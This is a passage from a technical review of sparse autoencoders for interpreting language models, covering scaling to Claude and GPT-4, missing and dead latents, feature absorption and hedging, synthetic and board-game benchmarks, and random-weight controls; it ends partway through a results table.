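People can't do all of this by hand for thousands or millions of latents. Bricken and colleagues adapted an automatic method that Bills and colleagues had developed for single units. They gave the language model Claude examples of text on which a latent was active, at various strengths, and asked it to explain the latent. Claude then used only that explanation to predict the latent's activation on 540 new tokens. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations, and it was significantly higher for latents than for the units of the model being studied.

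In another test, Claude used the explanation to decide whether the latent or unit made a given token more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for units, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

One of the researchers also scored 162 latents and units without knowing which were which. The median unit scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. He scored weak activations as well as strong ones, because a mixed unit can look clean to someone who inspects only its strongest activations.

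A latent's name can be incomplete even when it scores well. Bricken and colleagues studied one latent, for Arabic script, in detail. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active. The share rises to 98 per cent for strong activations and falls to 25 per cent for the weakest. The latent is also inactive on some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-" ("the") in five of the examples, where another latent is active instead. The name "Arabic script" is a good description of the tokens that activate the latent, but it doesn't reliably predict which Arabic tokens will do so.

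Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure at scale whether a latent responds to every mention of a concept. Doing so requires an unbiased collection of such mentions, and there is no obvious way to obtain one for an abstract concept. Most automatic scores therefore measure false alarms better than omissions.

### From a toy model to Claude and GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues decomposed a one-layer model with 512 units in its feed-forward block. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from it. In the autoencoder with 4,096 latents, they found latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and mathematical prose. For each latent they studied closely, they showed that no single unit detected the same category. For instance, the direction for Arabic script had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 units, and the three largest in magnitude were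 all negative.

Many of the latents were narrower than a linguist would have expected. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Such latents are useful for prediction because, for example, the nouns that follow "the" in mathematical text differ from those that follow it elsewhere.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The loss fell approximately as a power law with increasing compute when the compute was split optimally between more latents and longer training.

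The best-known latent in the dictionary of 34 million latents responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, it was the most active latent for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. These responses show that it can't be tracking the English name alone. It responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

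Templeton and colleagues checked whether the dictionary had merely found units from earlier layers. For 82 per cent of a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, no unit had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. They also used the automatic method to compare 100 random latents with 100 random units, and the latents were again easier to interpret.

A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues reported that they had trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. This dictionary and those for Claude showed that the method can run on very large models. Neither team could tell how many of the model's features it had found, because nobody had a list of them.

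### Latents nobody was looking for

A probe finds only labelled categories, so the best argument for an unlabelled method is finding a latent that people would not have thought to look for.

Bricken and colleagues found three latents in their dictionary that responded to base64, a code that writes any data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. One latent preferred letters and another preferred single digits. This distinction follows from how the model's text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row usually form one token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit token. The researchers could see no rule for the third latent until they decoded the strings that activated it and found that they contained ordinary text, unlike the strings for the other two.

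This latent might easily have been classed with the features "not easily described", like units 5 and 6 in Elman and Zipser's chart. That chart showed only averages, but Bricken and colleagues could look through many individual examples, and they found the clue in a recurring token that decodes to six spaces. Some latents that seem meaningless may have an explanation that nobody has found yet, although people can also see patterns where there are none.

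One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to errors in computer code, including division by zero, unsuitable inputs and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, including one that only called another function to do the adding. Programmers would recognise both distinctions, but few would have thought to train a probe for them.

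Other latents were harder to anticipate. When a user asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do, a latent for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Asking the model about itself activated latents for ghosts and souls, for people who insincerely say they are fine, and for fictional characters who realise they are in a story. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into this. A latent for consciousness can be active because the model is about to deny being conscious.

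### Open dictionaries and other designs

Google's Gemma models have downloadable weights. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family. The technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU autoencoders trained on every layer of models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers can therefore examine a complete model, whereas Templeton and colleagues worked with one layer of a model whose weights are not public.

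The collection also lets researchers choose a dictionary's size and sparsity. For one of the 4-billion-parameter models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* offers dictionaries with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, at three levels of sparsity ranging from 10–20 active latents per token to 60–150. It recommends the two middle sizes and 30–60 active latents for most tasks. These recommendations are practical and do not imply that the model has 64,000 or 256,000 features.

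Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives. A transcoder therefore imitates a step of the model's computation with sparse latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 latents for the Qwen 3 models, and explains that a cross-layer version also learns to predict contributions to the outputs of later blocks. A crosscoder, as defined in *fmxcoders* (2026), uses one set of latents to reconstruct several layers together, so a feature that persists across layers doesn't need a new latent in each.

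Two recent papers cast doubt on how much a dictionary adds to the units of a feed-forward block. The block can be seen as a memory in which each unit's input weights are a key to match and its output weights are the value to retrieve. The first paper's title states its conclusion, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The second, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

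These conclusions don't contradict the low correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet, since Templeton and colleagues decomposed the residual stream. Single units are more likely to represent categories in a feed-forward block than in the residual stream, so a transcoder that imitates the block well could easily learn features that match some of those units. Researchers could have found any such features without training a dictionary.

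Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the main groups working on the method, also said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", even as it released more of them.

### Rare concepts and silent latents

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas of the city, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. For each borough, they gave the model a sentence about it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and judged whether an automatic explanation of any of them specifically mentioned the borough. This search could have missed latents for a few boroughs, but probably not for 40 per cent of them.

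Word frequency explained most of the omissions. The researchers took between 100 and 200 one-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. The counts were imperfect, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb, but the pattern was similar in all four categories.

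Latents that are never active made the effective dictionaries smaller than their nominal size. The researchers called a latent dead if it was silent throughout a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many in use. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use to have the same chance.

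The test for dead latents becomes unreliable at such frequencies. A latent that activates once every 12 million tokens on average has about a 43 per cent chance of never activating in a random sample of 10 million. Some latents counted as dead may therefore be very rare, though this is unlikely to explain why two thirds of all latents never activated.

Researchers have made progress in reducing the number of dead latents. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to point towards activation vectors that the dictionary reconstructed badly, but 168 of their 4,096 latents still never activated in 100 million examples, and they set aside another 292 as extremely rare and unusual. Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7 per cent of their 16 million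 latents for GPT-4 were dead at the end of training.

Even with more working latents, whether an autoencoder learns a concept still depends on how often the concept appears in the training data. The autoencoder minimises its average loss over all tokens, and a concept that appears once in a billion tokens contributes almost nothing to that average, however important it is when it appears. Researchers who want to find a particular rare concept would have to include more text about it in the training data, which means choosing in advance what to look for.

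Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text similar to the model's own training data, so words that were rare in one dataset were also rare in the other. They therefore could not tell whether a missing latent was due to the model's training data or the autoencoder's. The model may represent the concept only weakly, or the autoencoder may have had too few examples of it.

A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone searching the latents one at a time would not find the city.

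### What the reconstruction leaves out

An explained variance of 65 per cent leaves about a third of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some of it might be irrelevant to the model, and researchers can test this by putting the reconstruction in place of the original activations and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Bricken and colleagues compared the resulting loss with the loss when the feed-forward block outputs nothing:

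loss recovered = (loss without the block − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the block − original loss)

The result was 79 per cent for the dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5 per cent for one of 131,072. Bricken and colleagues advised caution with these figures because they expected a long tail of features, with each further percentage point requiring many more latents than the last.

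The figure also depends on a generous comparison with a model that has had a whole block removed. Removing a block damages a model so badly that a reconstruction can undo most of the damage and still leave the model performing much worse than the original. Gao and colleagues used a stricter scale. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

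Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. For each token, they subtracted the reconstruction from the original activation vector to get an error vector, then tested how well a linear function of the original vector could predict it. The function predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its length.

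If a dictionary lacked some features, the error would contain their directions, and a linear function could predict much of the error from the original vector. A larger dictionary might then supply the missing features. The half of the error that a linear function can't predict seems to be different, since Engels and colleagues found fewer unlearned features in it and autoencoders trained on it did worse. That half still accounted for a proportional share of the model's loss in performance when they used the reconstructions. Larger autoencoders also made their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so additional latents did not help equally on all tokens.

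They tried to reduce the unpredictable error in two ways. Searching harder for the best combination of latents, with the dictionary unchanged, reduced it only slightly, so the encoder's simplicity is not the main cause, at least in the Gemma 2 models they studied. Predicting part of the error from the outputs of an autoencoder in an earlier layer reduced it more. Their results do not show whether the remaining error comes from features that no set of fixed directions can describe.

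### Features that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that each feature is one direction, and that the activation vector moves further along it as the feature gets stronger. Some quantities, such as the day of the week, do not fit this description. The days form a cycle in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and a circle can represent these distances but a straight line cannot.

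*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for truly two-dimensional features. Any point in a plane can be described by two coordinates. If these vary independently, the plane contains two separate features. If they are never both nonzero, it contains a mixture of two features. A feature is truly two-dimensional only if neither description applies, whichever axes one uses. A circle passes this test because knowing one coordinate restricts the other to two values, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

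Engels et al. (2024) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents from an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the result. In one group, the seven days appeared in order around a circle, which no single latent represented.

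The autoencoder needs a group of latents because of the sparsity penalty. Take a circle of radius 1 on which every point is equally common, and place m latents evenly around it. The hardest point to reconstruct is halfway between two neighbouring latents. Two active latents can reconstruct it exactly, with an L1 penalty of 1/cos(180°/m). If only one latent may be active, the smallest possible squared error at that point is sin²(180°/m).

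| Latents around the circle | Highest L1 penalty with exact reconstruction | Highest squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 1.005 | 0.01 |

Two coordinates describe the circle completely, but the autoencoder keeps gaining from more latents, each covering a shorter arc. This is a simple case of Dorrell's result for dictionaries of unlimited size. For the days, seven latents is a natural place to stop, with one for each day. Someone who inspected them would find them clean and correctly named, and might never notice that the model represents the days as a cycle.

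A continuous quantity has no such stopping point. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text whose lines all have about the same width. To predict line breaks, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it receives tokens of different lengths and no character count.

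Gurnee and colleagues found that the count lies along a curve in a space of only a few dimensions. Their dictionary, a crosscoder, divided this curve among a family of latents, each active over its own range of counts. They compared these latents to place cells, brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular location. Each latent has a reasonable name, such as "near the middle of a line", but no single latent represents the count itself, which varies smoothly along the curve.

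The curvature lets a later layer respond to a count of about 40 using one weighted sum of the activations. If the counts lay along a straight line, any weighted sum would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same as the count increased, so it couldn't be highest at a value in the middle. According to Gurnee and colleagues, attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens, also twist the curve for the current count to compare it with the line width. Describing this comparison with separate latents would take many connections between two families of latents, while the geometric description takes one twist.

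The obvious remedy is to study groups of latents instead of single ones, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues did. Their grouping needed no labels, and it recovered the circles from dictionaries not designed to represent them. But grouping can recover only what the dictionary has kept, and someone still has to recognise what a group represents. The order of the days is easy to spot because everyone knows it. The researchers who studied the line-breaking curve could average the activations at each character count because they knew how to count characters. An unfamiliar quantity would have no known order or count, so its latents might look like loosely related features.

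## Tests where the categories are known

Templeton and colleagues found that their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for some London boroughs. They could check this because the boroughs are publicly listed, but no such list exists for a language model's features. Missing a feature that no one has thought of may slightly increase the reconstruction error, but the size of the error does not show which feature is missing. Researchers have therefore tested the method on data and models for which they know at least part of the answer in advance.

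### Activations built from a known list

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activation vectors with a program instead of a language model. The program gives each of 16,384 features a unit vector in 768 dimensions, starting from random directions and adjusting them to reduce their overlap. To make an activation vector, it chooses which features are active, gives each a strength, and adds up their unit vectors weighted by strength. Every feature is therefore a single direction, which matches the assumption behind sparse autoencoders.

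On average, 34 features are active per vector. The most common feature is active in about 40 per cent of vectors and the rarest in about 0.05 per cent. The features occur together in patterns meant to resemble those in real data. Two thirds of them belong to family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as every golden retriever is a dog. At most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. Features also have weaker random correlations with each other.

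Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several designs of autoencoder on these vectors, each with 4,096 latents, because they expect dictionaries for real models to have fewer latents than the model has features. They paired each latent with the feature closest to it in direction and treated the latent as a detector for that feature. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The F1 score combines the two:

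F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the vectors contained nearly all the information needed to detect those features.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much worse learning without labels does, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1 but counted a latent as active whenever its activation was above 0. But the score also overstates how well the dictionaries recover the features, because it is an average over latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the features, and the features without a latent do not lower the average.

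Autoencoders that reconstructed well did not necessarily recover the categories well. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents but explained relatively little of the variance. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposed for features that form hierarchies, explained the most variance but had poor latents. They have no separate encoder, and instead select the latent whose direction best fits the vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what remains.

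Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions to test how overlap between features affects Matching Pursuit. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlapped more, and Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the true features less well. Apparently, a flexible search can use the overlap to fit a vector with the wrong directions. This supports Bricken and colleagues' preference for a simple encoder.

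A latent can have the right direction and still detect its feature poorly. When the researchers made each feature's strength more variable, the latents' directions matched the true ones better, but F1 fell for every design. Strong activations make a direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference from other features.

### Too few latents, or too few active

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe a failure they call hedging. If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, its latents merge parts of different features. The researchers trace this to the reconstruction error, not to the pressure for sparsity.

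A simple case shows how it happens. Let f and g be two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Suppose that one latent is active exactly when f is present and that no latent is available for g. To minimise the squared error, the autoencoder's constant vector has to equal the average input when the latent is off. The latent's direction then has to supply the difference between that average and the average when the latent is on:

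direction = f + [P(g | f) − P(g | no f)] × g

If g is equally common with and without f, the bracket is 0 and the latent points along f. If g is present in 60 per cent of the vectors that contain f and 10 per cent of the others, the best direction is f + 0.5g, about 27 degrees from f. If g is rarer when f is present, the direction contains a negative amount of g. A separate latent for g would remove the reason for mixing f and g, which fits the finding that hedging is worse in narrower dictionaries.

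Chanin and colleagues are almost certain that dictionaries for language models meet both conditions. They suspect that hedging is a main reason sparse autoencoders do worse than probes trained with labels.

Allowing too few latents to be active has a similar effect. If two features are present but the autoencoder can use only one latent, it can reduce the error by putting some of both into that latent. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with an average of 11 active features per vector. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. With 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correct latents. With five, every latent was wrong to some extent, and those for common features were the least accurate.

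In a language model, nobody knows the correct number. On SynthSAEBench, allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

### Models that have learned a grammar

Synthetic vectors can't test whether a feature matters to a model, because there is no model. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, therefore trained small transformers on text generated from three grammars they had written. The grammars produce arithmetic expressions, simple English-like sentences, and matched brackets of two types. More than 99 per cent of the strings the trained models generated were grammatical.

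In the arithmetic grammar, each operator comes before its operands and takes one, two or three of them. A model can therefore detect when an expression is complete by counting the operands still needed. The count starts at 1, each digit lowers it by 1, and an operator that takes n operands raises it by n − 1. After a three-operand operator and one digit, the count is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with between 128 and 1,024 latents on the output of the first block of each two-block transformer. One latent was active exactly when the count was 1. Others responded to deeply nested brackets, to matching pairs of brackets, or to a single part of speech, such as adjectives. All of these correspond to quantities in the grammars, and the autoencoders found them without labels.

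Whether the autoencoders found the known categories depended heavily on the training settings. Autoencoders with TopK sparsity had more interpretable latents than those with an L1 penalty. Menon and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how many of the strings the model then generated were valid. The results below are averages over dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so even where the average is low, some settings may have done better.

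| Grammar | L1, no normalisation | TopK, no normalisation | TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.01% | 49% | 0.06% |
| Arithmetic | 33% | 99.9% | 0% |
| English-like | 0.3% | 92% | 0.4% |

Rescaling the vectors looks like a technical detail, but it made the difference between a nearly perfect substitute and a useless one.

The latents also failed a more demanding test. Menon and colleagues gave the arithmetic model an unfinished expression that still needed four operands, and held the "count is 1" latent at its maximum while the model completed the expression. If the model relied on that latent, it should have stopped after one operand, but it produced all four. Setting the latent to 0 or to a large negative value also changed nothing. In the English-like model, the latent for adjectives had no visible effect. The latents tracked quantities in the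 grammar, but the models either did not use them or had the same information elsewhere.

### Models that have learned a board game

Board games provide a larger set of known facts. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a model that was trained on lists of Othello moves without being given the rules or the board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. There are far too many possible games to memorise, so a model that reliably predicts legal moves probably keeps track of the discs.

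In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two similar models, one trained on 20 million random Othello games and the other on 16 million human chess games. They checked the latents against a list of facts about the board. The chess list had 768 facts, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares.

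Their first score, coverage, takes the F1 of the best single latent for each fact and averages it over the list. The second, reconstruction, allows latents to work together. It keeps only latents that detect some fact with at least 95 per cent precision, and counts a fact as true if any of its latents is active. F1 then measures how well the result matches the actual board. The best results were:

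| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two scores suggests that many facts are spread over several latents. Suppose four latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different quarter of the positions that have one, with no false alarms. Each has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, but together they detect the knight perfectly. The dictionary therefore contains much of the information about the board, but often in narrower categories than those on the list.

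Comparison with the known answers also revealed differences that the usual measures missed. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents were no better than those with 4,096 on sparsity or on how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructions, but they scored higher on the facts about the board.

A low score can also mean that the list and the model represent the board differently. Most of the interpretable latents tracked facts relative to the player whose turn it was, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's move, when the two descriptions agree. In a less familiar domain, researchers might not know to do this.

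### A silent exception

Spelling can serve as a test in ordinary language models, since anyone can check whether a word starts with S. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prompted the model Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then searched Google's published dictionaries for the latent that best matched each probe. These latents detected the letters less well than the probes did in every dictionary.

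In one dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short". Latent 1085 was active on variants of "short" instead.

The sparsity penalty explains the exception. If p is the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1, the activation vector for "short" is p + c. As with /b/ and /a/ in [ba], either two latents or one can reproduce this vector perfectly, but using two gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent of length 1 along the sum gives 1.41.

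For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must not activate on "short". Encoder weights of p − c can achieve this, because the total is 1 for an S word without c and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The direction the latent adds to the reconstruction is still p, so the latent looks perfect to someone who inspects only that direction.

Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. They prove that it lowers the penalty in a version of the autoencoder where the directions can have any length. The single latent can then have direction p + c and an activation of 1, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. If absorption is partial and the "short" latent takes over only a share δ of p, the penalty is 2 − δ and the reconstruction is still perfect. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by gradually moving towards full absorption.

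The measurements in Gemma fit this account. The direction of the "short" latent was only about a fifth as similar to the probe for S as the direction of the main S latent was. But on the word "short", it was about five times as active as the S latent usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to 0 greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S direction from that latent.

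Absorption can make a latent an unreliable detector of a category. Someone checking examples that activate latent 6510 would find mostly words starting with S and could reasonably conclude that it detects them. Those examples would not show the words it misses. The omissions are also systematic, because the latent can miss every occurrence of a word that has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues give bias and deceptive behaviour as examples of categories that a detector has to cover fully. Nobody has a complete list of cases to check for those categories, whereas one can list the words starting with S.

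The exceptions can make up a large share of a category. In an artificial example, the researchers made a general feature active in 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. The general latent did not activate when the specific feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the general feature's cases even though its direction was correct. When the features were independent, the same autoencoder learned all of them perfectly.

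Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 models. It was more common in dictionaries with more latents or fewer active ones. A larger dictionary should reduce hedging, but it can make absorption worse, so no single size is likely to avoid both problems.

### Proposed repairs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies Matryoshka training to dictionaries, and this training penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest group of latents contains the one for "starts with S", and only a larger group contains the one for "short". The small group has to reconstruct p + c without the "short" latent. If the S latent is active, c remains and the squared error is 1. If it is inactive, p + c remains and the squared error is 2. Absorption still reduces activity in the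 full dictionary, but it now adds 1 to the small group's error each time the word "short" occurs.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents on SynthSAEBench but reconstructed their inputs less accurately. Many of their latents also almost never activated when the limit on active latents was low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced this problem with an extra training term for each group of latents but did not eliminate it. Hedging is another likely problem, because the smallest group is a very narrow dictionary. *Feature Hedging* proposes a modified Matryoshka design based on its analysis of hedging.

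Karvonen and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty. Their method, p-annealing, raises each activation to a power before summing. The power falls from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents. The resulting dictionaries covered more facts about the board than those trained with an ordinary L1 penalty.

But a penalty that counts latents favours absorption more. At a power of 0.2, the penalty for the two "short" latents is still 2, while the penalty for the single latent is 1.41^0.2, or about 1.07. This method is therefore unlikely to prevent absorption. TopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents directly, also showed absorption.

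Menon and colleagues tried to make the latents affect the model's output. For each token, they found the most similar token in the same string, mixed the two sets of latents in a random proportion and ran the rest of the model on the mixture. They penalized any difference between the result and the model's two original outputs mixed in the same proportion. After this training, adjusting the adjective latent did change which parts of speech the English-like model produced, but the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the adjustment became large.

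The penalty produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. It produced none for the bracket and arithmetic grammars. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the mixing test, which only a linear function passes exactly. In their English-like grammar, an adjective always has the same possible successors, so its effect on the output can be nearly linear. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, and the model needs attention, a highly nonlinear operation, to determine that.

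### How far the results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on their synthetic data is unlikely to work on real models, because the data satisfy the assumption behind the design. Failures are therefore more informative than successes. The size of a failure is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many features there are, how much they overlap and how strongly they are correlated, and nobody knows these values for a language model.

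They also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. The benchmark shows that autoencoders fail even when this assumption is true, but it doesn't rule out that real models also violate it. A dictionary that passed every synthetic test could still split the cycle of weekdays in a real model into seven separate latents.

Some of the benchmark's results agree with tests on language models. In both, Matryoshka autoencoders have good latents despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit shows the opposite pattern. This agreement is evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations in relevant ways. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers built hierarchy and correlation into the data, and earlier research had already linked both to autoencoder failures.

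Board-game models are probably harder for a sparse autoencoder than language models, because most of the board matters at every move, whereas most of what a language model knows is irrelevant to any given sentence. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionaries for an Othello model had far more active latents than those for language models. In some late layers of the Othello model, the average was close to 128, the number of dimensions in the layer. Coverage of about 0.5 on board facts may therefore underestimate what the method can do with text.

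The evidence for absorption needs the least extrapolation because it comes from language models, but the hierarchy involved is unusually strict, since the word "short" always starts with S. In another artificial example, Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature occur without the general one 5 per cent of the time. When both were present, the general latent's activation fell to 0.67 instead of 0. Their absorption rate counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive, so it would exclude this weaker form.

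## Random controls

Researchers have to judge a dictionary for a real language model by indirect scores, such as how much variance it explains or how well people can describe its latents. A high score is evidence of recovery only if a dictionary that has recovered nothing would score lower. Elman and Zipser's 1988 study did not make this comparison.

Researchers can randomise the weights of either the autoencoder or the language model. Randomising the autoencoder shows how much of a score comes from training it, and randomising the language model shows how much comes from anything that model learned.

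### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues first used artificial vectors to test whether good reconstruction implies recovery of the true features. They built each vector from about 20 of 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Their autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per vector, to match the true numbers. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

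When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. The researchers then made some features thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real text. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in this test, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

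Two calculations show how this is possible. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, so a dictionary can miss the rest with only a modest increase in reconstruction error. Wrong directions can also reduce this error. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12 per cent of its squared length. Repeating this with 20 latents could remove most of the vector even if no direction matched a planted feature.

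TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the data did determine the answer, and the other three designs must have gone wrong in training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every vector, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Their training settings may also have mattered. On SynthSAEBench, their Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true directions worst of the four designs (an average cosine of 0.31 with 20 active latents, against 0.64 for TopK), whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka latents detected features best. Although the two teams used different scores, this discrepancy makes it rash to conclude that three of the four designs can't recover features.

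### Freezing half of an autoencoder

The second part of the study used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped versions alongside the normal one:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
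- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, and the autoencoder learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random start.

Besides explained variance, they used three tests. In the interpretability test, a language model described a latent from the passages that activated it most, and a second copy of the model used the description to pick out the 50 activating passages from a set of 100. In the probing test, they trained a probe on only the latent whose average activation differed most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing scores 0.5 on these two tests.

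The causal editing test replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to select which latents to replace. A good edit changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active on average:

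| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
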